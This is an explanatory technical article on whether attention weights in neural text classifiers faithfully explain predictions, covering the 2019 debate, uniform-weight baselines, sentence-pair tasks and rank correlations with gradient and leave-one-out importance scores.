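# Testing whether attention weights are useful explanations of text classifiers, and whether the result holds across experimental setups

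## How attention works in a text classifier, and four meanings of "useful"

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "diabetes" or "no diabetes" for a hospital discharge summary. Many neural text classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word in the text a non-negative number called its attention weight. The weights in a text sum to 1. The classifier uses them to take a weighted average of the words' representations, then computes its output from that average. Because words with larger weights count for more in the average, researchers began colouring the words of a text by weight and reading the colours as an account of which words mattered.

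Attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural systems compressed each source sentence into one fixed-length vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, so their model computes new weights over the source words for each word of the translation. They also looked at which source words received the weight, and found that the pairings agreed well with their intuition. Researchers later adopted attention in text classifiers and continued to inspect the weights.

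Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged that habit in *Attention is not Explanation*, arguing that the weights do not give meaningful explanations of predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. The value of attention weights as evidence about a model's behaviour is still contested, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which notes that the studies behind the dispute mostly examined encoder models on classification tasks.

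### From words to a prediction

Most of the dispute concerns one design, a small network by present standards, which Jain and Wallace built and others copied. The network first splits the text into tokens, mostly whole words, and looks up a vector for each, called its embedding. The embedding has 300 numbers in nearly all of Jain and Wallace's models and is the same wherever the token occurs.

An encoder then turns the embeddings of a text with n words into n new vectors, the hidden states h₁ to hₙ, one for each position. The main encoder in these studies is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once from left to right and once from right to left, carrying information from word to word. The hidden state at the position of "good" can therefore hold information about a "not" two words earlier, or about the whole review. An encoder that combines information from different words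 in this way is called a contextual encoder. Jain and Wallace also built models with a feed-forward layer that transforms each embedding separately, so each hidden state depends only on its own word. Wiegreffe and Pinter use a similar encoder, which they call an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

Next comes the attention layer. A scoring function compares each hidden state hᵢ with another vector, the query q, and returns a single number sᵢ. Two scoring functions are common. Additive attention, which goes back to Bahdanau and colleagues, passes both vectors through a small network:

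sᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v, while tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Scaled dot-product attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the vectors' length m:

sᵢ = hᵢ·q / √m

The division matters when the vectors are long, because a sum over many products tends to be large in magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues report that the two functions perform similarly for short vectors, but that the dot product performs worse than additive attention for long ones unless it is scaled. The dot product is faster to compute. Jain and Wallace tried both functions and got broadly comparable results.

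What the query q encodes depends on the task. When a model answers a question about a passage, q encodes the question. In natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, q encodes the second sentence. A plain classifier has only one text and nothing to compare it with. For this case, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) replaces the query term with a constant b and v with a learned vector c.

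sᵢ = cᵀ tanh(Whᵢ + b)

Scores can have any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to 1. The layer then uses these weights to average the hidden states, giving Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ. A final layer multiplies this average by a parameter vector θ to get a score z. For two classes, the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts the score into a probability.

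Multiplying the weighted average of the hidden states by θ gives the same result as multiplying each hidden state by θ first and then averaging, so z = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ·hᵢ). Here θ·hᵢ is the evidence for the positive class at position i. Each position contributes its weight times its evidence, but the attention map shows only the weight.

### A classifier with three words

Take a review that consists of the words "good", "fun" and "dull", and suppose their hidden states carry evidence of +1, +1 and −2. Suppose also that the scoring function returns about 1.95, 0.69 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the attention weights are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The final score is then

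0.70 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × (−2) = 0.70

and σ(0.70) is about 0.67. The classifier returns "positive" with a probability of 0.67.

A map of these weights shows "good" in a strong colour, "fun" in a pale one and "dull" almost blank. The strong colour for "good" is reasonable, since that word supplies 0.70 of the score. But "fun" has twice the weight of "dull", although both words move the score by 0.20, in opposite directions. Attention weights are never negative, so a reader of the map cannot tell that "dull" counts against the prediction.

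In this example each piece of evidence belongs to a word, but in a BiLSTM it belongs to a position, which may hold information from anywhere in the text. In an extreme case, the encoder could spread its information about the review so evenly that all three hidden states carry evidence of +0.70. Weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 would still give a probability of 0.67, but so would any other weights, because an average of equal numbers is the same however they are weighted. Jain and Wallace suspect a milder form of this problem in their recurrent models, where the weights apply to hidden states that every word may have influenced, but the map displays them over single words.

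Researchers who alter attention weights have to measure how far the weights moved and how far the output moved. Both of the 2019 papers use the same two distances. For outputs they take the total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two output distributions p and r:

TVD(p, r) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − rₖ|

The sum runs over the classes. With two classes, TVD is the difference between the two probabilities of "positive". If every weight in the three-word classifier becomes one third, the score falls to 0 and the probability to 0.50, so the TVD is about 0.17.

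For attention weights they take the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares two sets of weights, a and b, with their midpoint m = (a + b)/2:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a ‖ m) + ½ KL(b ‖ m), where KL(a ‖ m) = Σᵢ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ)

JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) when no word has weight in both sets. Softmax never returns an exact zero, so real attention weights can only come close to that maximum. Changing the weights from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to equal thirds gives a JSD of about 0.07. If "good" and "fun" swap weights instead, the JSD is larger, about 0.15, but the TVD is zero because the two words carry the same evidence. JSD and TVD need not rise together, and much of the dispute is about how to interpret cases where they don't.

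### Four meanings of attention utility

Attention utility is how much the attention weights contribute to a model, or how much someone can learn about the model from them. A claim about attention utility means little unless we know which test it is based on, and four quite different tests appear in the literature.

The simplest meaning of "useful" is accuracy: attention weights are useful if the classifier labels texts better with them than with a uniform baseline, in which every weight is one divided by the number of words. Another meaning is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models,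 still organises the evaluation of explanations around these two concepts.

In the last meaning, an explanation is useful if it helps another model learn. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, with and without the teacher's explanations. They measure the value of the explanations by how much they increase the student's agreement with the teacher on new texts. The student never sees explanations at test time, since an explanation could give away the answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead give the attention weights to a simpler network, which has to predict the correct label.

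These are four separate qualities, and the three-word classifier shows that attention weights can have some without the others. In the version where every hidden state carries +0.70, the map puts most of its weight on "good", which most people would accept as a reason for a positive verdict. The weights might also help a second learner that handles words one at a time, by steering it towards a word with a clear sentiment. But they have no effect on the output, so they do not improve accuracy or reflect what drove the prediction.

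With the original evidence of +1, +1 and −2 and weights of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the score is −1.40 and the probability of "positive" is about 0.20. The word "dull" drove this prediction, and the map shows that. But if the reviewer recommended the film, the prediction is wrong, and equal weights would have come closer to the truth. A second learner trying to find the correct label would then do worse by following the map. Someone who has read the reviewer's other work may also find the map odd.

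Attention can also improve accuracy without being useful in the other three senses. A BiLSTM may gather a summary of the review at the position of the final full stop. An attention layer that puts nearly all its weight there may well improve the classifier, but a reader would learn from the attention map only that the full stop was important. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), an introduction to the debate, cites work by Mohankumar and co-authors in which recurrent classifiers gave a significant amount of attention to punctuation on several datasets.

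Wiegreffe and Pinter's results show that a classifier can be accurate even when its attention weights don't help another model. They trained a film-review classifier to have weights unlike the usual ones. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) was 0.905, against 0.879 for the uniform baseline. But when they gave its weights to the simpler network, that network scored 0.700, well below its 0.863 with equal weights. An explanation can also help a learner without faithfully describing a network's computation. Pruthi and colleagues gave a student model passages that people had highlighted in 600 film reviews, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5%.

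Of these differences, the one between plausibility and faithfulness has the most serious consequences, because people tend to trust a convincing attention map. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached that prediction. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

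They also show that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights never reflect how the model reached its prediction.

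Bibal and colleagues summarise a less artificial case from another 2020 study with Pruthi as first author. The researchers trained classifiers on gender-biased data and penalised attention weight on words such as pronouns. The classifiers still relied on those words, but the attention maps no longer showed them, and people who looked at the maps thought the classifiers were unbiased.

A similar gap appears in models trained normally, with no intention to mislead. Vashishth and colleagues asked annotators whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to predictions on film reviews. They said yes for 84% of the maps with the original weights. After the researchers shuffled the weights, most maps made no sense to the annotators, but 84% of the predictions were still correct.

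Evidence from language models is similar. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored explanations from three language models for faithfulness and for overlap with words that people had highlighted. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation (much under 0.14), but it is very unlikely to have missed a strong one.

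Models can be trained for plausibility. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) added a term to the training objective of a BiLSTM classifier that rewards attention weights for matching human highlights. The match improved on all three datasets. Classification performance held up for hate-speech posts and restaurant reviews but dropped for sentence pairs. A convincing attention map from such a model is evidence that the extra training worked, but human approval of the map cannot establish whether the model relies on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would need no explanation.

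Inspecting the weights alone doesn't show whether they explain the model faithfully either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues, about models in general, that only an intervention on the model can establish causes. Whether an explanation is faithful will rarely have a clear yes or no answer, because any explanation simplifies the model and so departs from it somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and set of inputs.

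### The datasets and the positions of 2019

A result about whether attention is useful applies to the experimental setup that produced it: the dataset, task, encoder, attention function, training run and test. Six English datasets, each with two classes, recur across the studies. Jain and Wallace prepared them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same versions.

| Dataset | Task | Average length (tokens) | Training texts |
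|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Positive or negative sentence from a film review | 19 | 6,355 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 179 | 25,000 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 60,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey post | 115 | 1,426 |
| Diabetes (MIMIC) | Discharge summary with or without the code for diabetes | 1,858 | 7,734 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | Acute or chronic anemia, from a discharge summary | 2,188 | 5,098 |

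MIMIC is a database of electronic health records. Its summaries are roughly a hundred times as long as the sentences in SST, so the same attention weight means something different in each. The average weight is about 0.05 in a text of 19 tokens and less than 0.0005 in a text of 2,188 tokens. A word with a weight of 0.05 is therefore ordinary in the shorter text, but has about a hundred times the average weight in the longer one. The datasets also differ in class balance. IMDb has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, while fewer than one in five of the Diabetes training texts are positive. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and natural language inference, where the query comes from a second text.

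Jain and Wallace judged attention on these data by its faithfulness. They reasoned that if high weights mark the words responsible for a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their BiLSTM models met neither condition consistently, and they warned against building "just-so stories" on attention maps. They conceded that the other measures are not ground truth, that one prediction may have several good explanations, and that simpler encoders did better. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with other measures convincing but rejected the argument from changed weights. In their view, the answer depends on the definition of explanation, and a plausible rationale is still useful to someone who wants one even if a second exists. They also thought the earlier design left too much freedom, because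 Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For an average IMDb review, that meant 179 weights could be adjusted to reach one probability. No trained model had produced the resulting weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter saw no reason to treat them as equally good explanations.

The two sides disagree partly about premises that neither side's experiments can test. In Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis, Jain and Wallace assume that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation that changes while the decision stays the same must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models that make the same predictions share a reasoning process, so a faithful method should explain them alike. Later work has not brought the sides much closer. Bibal and colleagues found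 that contributors to the debate often base their claims on one or two tasks of their own choosing, with different embeddings and architectures around the attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also raised a practical problem, which was that someone with a particular classifier had no applicable way to measure how useful its attention weights were. They proposed first checking whether the classifier needs those weights at all.

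## First check: does the classifier need its attention weights?

The check takes one extra training run per classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second version of each model on the same data, with its attention weights fixed at equal values (the uniform baseline), and compared its test score with the original's. The baseline has the same kind of BiLSTM encoder and final layer, and both are still trained. If the baseline scores as well as the original, learning the attention weights did not improve accuracy. In that case, Wiegreffe and Pinter see no point in using the weights for any type of explanation.

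These are their F1 scores for the positive class:

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped the two news datasets from their remaining experiments because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They were concerned about the conclusions Jain and Wallace had drawn from such data. If a classifier does just as well with equal weights, we should expect other weights to leave its predictions unchanged, and this tells us little about classifiers that do need attention.

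Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST as a borderline case, although its difference is almost the same as that for 20 Newsgroups. They set no threshold and didn't report how much the scores vary between training runs. The 20 Newsgroups test set has only 334 posts, so a difference of 0.008 amounts to about three posts. The IMDb result is also uncertain. With learned weights, Jain and Wallace reported a score of 0.88, while Wiegreffe and Pinter got 0.902 when they reproduced the same design. That gap is about as large as the one between learned and uniform weights. Only the two medical datasets show a loss from uniform weights that is clearly larger than the differences between the two teams' scores.

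Text length is probably part of the reason. Jain and Wallace concede that positive Diabetes summaries tend to contain only a few indicative words. Suppose that in a summary of average length (1,858 tokens), one word carries evidence of +10 and the others carry none. With uniform weights, that word adds about 0.005 to the score, and the probability of "diabetes" is 0.501. If the word gets an attention weight of 0.3 instead, the score is 3 and the probability is 0.95.

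A BiLSTM can reduce this problem by spreading the evidence from one word over many positions, but an MLP encoder cannot. When Wiegreffe and Pinter ran the same comparison with an MLP on Diabetes, F1 was 0.404 with uniform weights and 0.699 with learned ones. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) studies the sparse case mathematically. After two training steps, the query in its attention model lines up with the signal, the weights become uneven, and the model's test error is lower than that of linear classifiers without attention.

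### Retraining the model or overriding its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their copies with uniform weights from the start. Another option is to train a classifier normally and impose uniform weights only at inference, when the finished model labels new texts. Vashishth and colleagues tried both, and the choice can change the answer completely.

They also tried random weights, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each word and rescaling the numbers to sum to 1. In addition, they shuffled the learned weights among the words of a text, but only at inference, because their software could not train through a shuffle. The table gives the normal model's accuracy and the change for each variant in percentage points. Yelp is a dataset of reviews with ratings.

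| Dataset | Normal accuracy | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, inference only | Random, retrained | Random, inference only | Permuted, inference only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −0.4 | −6.4 | −7.8 |

On IMDb, training the model with uniform attention weights lowers its score by 0.8 points, barely more than the margin of 0.7 that Vashishth and colleagues report around the normal score. Imposing uniform weights on an already trained model lowers the score by 6.3 points. How much attention seems to matter on IMDb therefore depends on whether the weights are made uniform before or after training.

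The three-word classifier from the previous section shows how both can be true. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 on evidence of +1, +1 and −2, its score was 0.70, and replacing the weights with equal thirds without retraining lowered it to 0. But if we retrain the model with equal thirds, the encoder can learn different evidence, such as +2.1, +0.6 and −0.6, which again averages 0.70. In general, for a text with n words, a model with equal weights reproduces the original score if its evidence at each position is n times the old weight times the old evidence.

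The retrained version tests whether an architecture, trained on a given dataset, can compensate for the loss of learned attention weights. The inference-only version measures how much one finished model depends on the weights it learned. However, its final layer receives averages unlike those it was trained on, and this mismatch may account for some of the 6.3 points. Vashishth and colleagues similarly attribute the smaller loss after retraining to the model becoming more robust to altered weights when it trains with them.

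The encoder should have more difficulty compensating for uniform attention weights in long texts. In a summary of 1,858 tokens, the evidence at one position would have to grow by a factor of more than 500 to match the effect of a weight of 0.3. Each number in a BiLSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, which limits how much the encoder can increase the evidence, although a larger θ in the final layer can help. This explanation fits the large loss on Diabetes, but none of these studies tested it directly.

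### Sentence pairs and the gating argument

Vashishth and colleagues also ran the check on tasks with two texts, and accuracy fell far more. In SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the second sentence (the hypothesis) may follow from the first (the premise), contradict it or do neither. Accuracy on SNLI was 75.7% with learned weights and fell by 41.8 points after retraining with uniform ones. It fell by 26.6 points on MultiNLI, a similar dataset, and by 31 to 48 points on four question-answering tasks.

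They explain the contrast by arguing that attention over a single text is only a gate. A gate is a part of a network that multiplies a signal by a number computed from that same signal:

f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The expression becomes the attention layer of a single-text classifier if f leaves its input unchanged, g is the scoring function cᵀ tanh(Whᵢ + b), and softmax replaces σ. With two texts, the weights also depend on the other text, so the expression does not reduce to the attention layer. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that weights reflect the reasoning behind a prediction in paired-text tasks but not in single-text tasks, where they are not really attention.

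The reduction is sound, except that softmax makes the positions compete while an ordinary gate treats each one independently. It also helps explain why retraining lowers performance so little on single texts. The weights depend only on text the BiLSTM has already read, so the encoder can learn to do the scaling itself. The encoder of a premise cannot do this because it has no access to the hypothesis.

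But calling the weights a gate leaves open whether they explain anything, so the conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow. A gate controls how much each position contributes to the average, so its values can be quite informative about what the model used. The paper's own figures show that trained IMDb and Yelp models depend on these gates for about six points of accuracy.

The experiment on pairs has a more serious problem. In Vashishth and colleagues' first pair model, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states. The hypothesis affects the output only by setting the weights, as in Jain and Wallace's SNLI model. Uniform weights therefore stop the model from focusing on particular words and also remove the hypothesis's effect on the output.

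The size of the loss suggests that the deletion accounts for nearly all of it. To build SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) gave crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Because each caption comes with all three labels, a model that sees only the caption should be right about a third of the time. Subtracting the 41.8-point loss from 75.7% leaves 33.9%, which is close to a third.

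A model can do SNLI without attention if both sentences reach the classifier. Bowman and colleagues encoded the two sentences separately, gave both vectors to a small network and got 77.6% with a recurrent encoder. Adding up the word vectors of each sentence instead gave 75.3%, about the same as the attention model of Vashishth and colleagues. Encoder sizes and tuning differ between the two studies, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the scores show that a model without attention need not do anywhere near 41.8 points worse on SNLI.

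Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, offer a fairer estimate. One recurrent network reads their premise, and a second one continues from its final memory and reads the hypothesis. Without attention this model scored 80.9% on SNLI. They then added attention over the premise, while the final state of the second network kept its own path to the classifier:

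h\* = tanh(Wᵖr + Wˣh_N)

Here r is the weighted average of the premise and h_N is the final state after both sentences. Accuracy rose 1.4 points to 82.3%. A version that computes new weights for every word of the hypothesis reached 83.5%. These gains are similar in size to those on single texts. The comparison removes the attention layer instead of making its weights uniform, but the model still receives the second sentence.

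Vashishth and colleagues also tested a variant of this model. With uniform weights, its score fell 44.2 points from 78.1%, again to 33.9%. This would be very hard to explain if h_N had still reached the classifier directly, so their variant probably lacked that path.

Their translation experiments are better evidence that some tasks need attention. A translation model produces one word at a time, using the previous word, a running state and the weighted average. With uniform weights, each step still gets information from the source sentence, but always as the same average. On the Multi30k dataset, retraining with uniform weights lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 10.4 points from 31.3. A single average works poorly because different words of a translation depend on different source words.

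For paired texts, the first step is to establish what information can reach the classifier only through the attention weights. If a whole sentence depends on them, the check will show a large drop in performance whether or not the classifier needs to focus on particular words. Giving the second sentence a path that bypasses attention makes the check fair but weakens the attention map as an explanation. Rocktäschel and colleagues advise care in interpreting their weights because the model can also use information that attention does not supply.

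### What passing and failing the check justify

A classifier passes the check if uniform weights make it less accurate. A pass shows that uneven weights help on that dataset with that encoder, but not that the classifier needed the particular weights in its attention map. Diabetes was the dataset with the largest loss under uniform weights, yet Wiegreffe and Pinter later trained a rival Diabetes model to have substantially different weights, and it matched the original's F1 of 0.775. Even when a classifier clearly passes, then, quite different attention maps can perform equally well.

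Failing the check justifies using the simpler model if only accuracy matters, and it makes the dataset a poor place to settle whether attention explains predictions in general. But failing is easier to over-interpret than passing, because a model can rely on its attention weights even when they don't improve its accuracy. Vashishth and colleagues found a clear case in a hierarchical model, which first weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences in each review. Retraining it with uniform weights on IMDb raised accuracy by 0.2 points, but overriding the trained model's attention weights lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

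Wiegreffe and Pinter's principle is therefore too strong as a claim about faithfulness. An explanation of a trained model has to describe what that model does, even if another model could have done equally well by other means.

Running both versions takes little more work than running one and is more informative. If the loss in accuracy is large at inference but small after retraining, this suggests that the model uses its attention weights but could have done without them. Small losses in both suggest that the weights have little effect on which label the model predicts. The weights may still affect its confidence, since a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Shuffling the weights text by text is a better way to detect such changes.

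### The same control in recent work

Researchers still use the uniform baseline, often for reasons unrelated to explanation. *SPD-MetaFormer Is What You Need for Small-Data Brain Decoding* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to two existing attention models that classify recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In this control, which the paper calls "locked-uniform", the weights stay equal during both training and evaluation. Across the two models and three tasks, with ten training runs per person, average performance changed by at most 0.36 points.

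Wang and colleagues report a 95% interval for each of the six differences, and every interval includes zero. The widest runs from −1.15 to +1.23 points, so that difference could still be about a point in either direction. They note that their intervals do not establish that the two kinds of weights are equivalent.

They also examined the learned weights, which were almost uniform. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal weights, the average evenness was above 0.998 in all six cases. This is partly because the models' scores always lie between 0 and 1, so softmax cannot make one weight more than about 2.7 times another. To test whether this limit explained the result, Wang and colleagues retrained the models with scores scaled up to allow sharper weights. The best settings, chosen on validation data, changed performance by between −0.95 and +1.28 points relative to uniform weights, and all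 the intervals again included zero. These models fail the check for a different reason from the IMDb classifiers, whose learned weights differ enough from uniform that overriding them lowers performance by six points. Measuring how uneven the weights are is an easy way to distinguish the two situations.

The inference-only version can even improve a model. *Pooling Helps, Learned Weighting Hurts In-Context* (2026) reports the effect of making a forecasting model's attention uniform in one block of layers at a time. For one set of Pacific tide forecasts, doing this in the first block reduced the error, measured relative to a simpler forecast, by 20.49 points. The trained model evidently depended on its learned weights in that block, and they made these forecasts worse. The study also has a useful baseline, a block whose attention was already nearly uniform. Overriding it should do almost nothing,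 so the changes it produced (at most 0.081 points) indicate how large an effect must be before it is worth interpreting.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) retrained text transformers with fixed random attention weights that do not depend on the input. This model scored 92.56% at classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, compared with 90.55% for a standard transformer. On a task that required looking up one item in a list, it scored 11.24%, while the standard transformer scored 100%. Dong and colleagues propose the comparison as a "litmus test" for whether a task requires reasoning from specific details in the context. Sentiment classification evidently requires little such reasoning.

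Other studies compare attention with a plain average (mean pooling) as ways to combine a model's word vectors into one, the step where the classifiers of 2019 used attention. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a compact model for turning text into vectors, found that mean pooling did best even though attention added many trainable parameters. It cites an earlier study that found the same for classification. Mean pooling also did best in *GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* (2026), on detecting machine-generated Arabic text. To explain this, the paper suggests that 5,298 training texts were too few to train the extra parameters, that the pretrained encoder already supplied good vectors, and that the telling features may be spread throughout a text.

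Attention helped much more in a study with simpler word vectors. Sakour and Sakour (2026), in *Enhancing Hyperspace Analogue to Language (HAL) Representations via Attention-Based Pooling*, classified IMDb reviews using vectors based on counts of which words occur near each other. Accuracy was 75.64% with mean pooling and 82.38% with attention, a difference of 6.74 points, compared with the 0.8 points Vashishth and colleagues found on the same dataset. Both accuracies are the best test results reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The larger difference is probably largely because the vectors stay fixed during training and the network, unlike a BiLSTM, cannot build a word's importance into its vector before averaging.

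## Comparing the weights with other importance scores and with human judgement

If a classifier passes the uniform-weights check, uneven attention weights improve its accuracy, but the words with the highest weights may still not be the ones that produced a prediction. Nobody has a list of the words that did, so researchers compare the weights with substitutes for that list. Some score the words by another method and test whether the attention weights rank them in the same order. Others ask people which words matter.

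### Gradient scores, leave-one-out scores and Kendall's tau

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two older feature attribution methods, which give each input word an importance score for one prediction. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted one word, ran the classifier on the shortened text and measured how far the output moved (the TVD). This takes n extra runs for a text of n words. The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes as one word's embedding grows by a tiny proportion, ignoring the direction of the change. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every word.

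Suppose a classifier reads the review "dull but good fun". Its encoder treats each word separately, and scaling a word's embedding scales its evidence by the same factor.

| Word | Attention weight | Evidence | Gradient score | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | +2 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| fun | 0.25 | +2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| but | 0.15 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.10 | −6 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

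The total score is 0.90, so the probability of "positive" is 0.71. Deleting "dull" raises the probability to 0.84 because the word is strong evidence against "positive". "Dull" is the second most important word in the review by both of the older scores, but it has the lowest attention weight.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by going through every pair of items:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

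Here C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones. The four words make six pairs. Attention ranks them good, fun, but, dull, while the leave-one-out order is good, dull, fun, but. The order differs for two pairs, "fun" and "dull" and "but" and "dull", and is the same for the other four, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The gradient and leave-one-out scores give the same order, so their tau is 1.

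### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace calculated tau for every test text and averaged the results within each class, for both the BiLSTM and their simple feed-forward encoder. This encoder, which they call "average", keeps the words separate until the attention layer combines them. The table gives the means for class 0, such as the negative reviews.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
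|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs, and 0.69 means about 85%. On 20 Newsgroups, the BiLSTM's attention and gradients agree on 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter set this dataset aside, among others, because uniform weights did almost as well as learned ones. Tau varies a lot around these means from text to text, at least for short texts, with a standard deviation of 0.21 on SST.

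One detail of the gradient calculation affects how to read the table. Changing a word's embedding would normally change the attention weights too, but Jain and Wallace held them fixed. They wanted to know how much the output changes if a word changes slightly while the model pays it the same attention as the heatmap shows. With the averaging encoder, the gradient score of word i is then

gᵢ = σ′(z) · αᵢ · |dᵢ|

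where dᵢ is the rate at which the word's evidence changes and σ′(z) is the same for every word in the text. The attention weight αᵢ is a factor in the very score that it is supposed to match, so some correlation follows from the design. In a BiLSTM, changing one word alters the hidden states at many positions, so its gradient score mixes many attention weights.

However, the contrast between the encoders does not depend on this choice. The model recalculates its attention after each deletion for leave-one-out scores, and the averaging encoder's mean correlation was still higher, by about 0.375.

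### How much a low correlation can show

Neither of the older scores is ground truth, as Jain and Wallace concede. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, so it can be close to zero for an important word if the output has levelled off. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that deleting a word may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd, even if the deleted word was unimportant. Jain and Wallace also accept that how much correlation a reliable explanation needs is subjective, but they still think that poor agreement with several such scores should worry anyone who relies on attention maps.

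Tau also counts every pair of words equally, even pairs no reader cares about. Suppose that attention and gradients agree perfectly on the three most important words in a 19-word sentence, the average length in SST, and order the other 16 at random. Of the 171 pairs, 51 include at least one of the top three words, and the rankings agree on all of those. Among the other 120, agreements and disagreements cancel out on average, so the expected tau is 51/171, or about 0.30. That is close to the SST figures for the BiLSTM, although someone reading a heatmap would see no disagreement that mattered. In an IMDb review of 179 words, the same agreement on three words would give an expected tau of only 0.03.

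Text length also affects statistical significance. For two unrelated rankings of 19 words, tau is more than about 0.33 from zero only one time in twenty. For 2,188 words, the average length in Anemia, the threshold is about 0.03. This is why the correlation with gradients was significant for 59% of the negative SST sentences but for essentially every Anemia summary, even though the mean correlations were nearly the same. A significant result for a long text is evidence that the two rankings are related, but the relation can be very weak.

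Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to the correlations, but give two reasons to doubt that noise is the whole problem. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet these generally agreed with each other much better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention. The difference was more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception for leave-one-out. Second, noise should also have lowered the correlations for the averaging encoder, but those were high.

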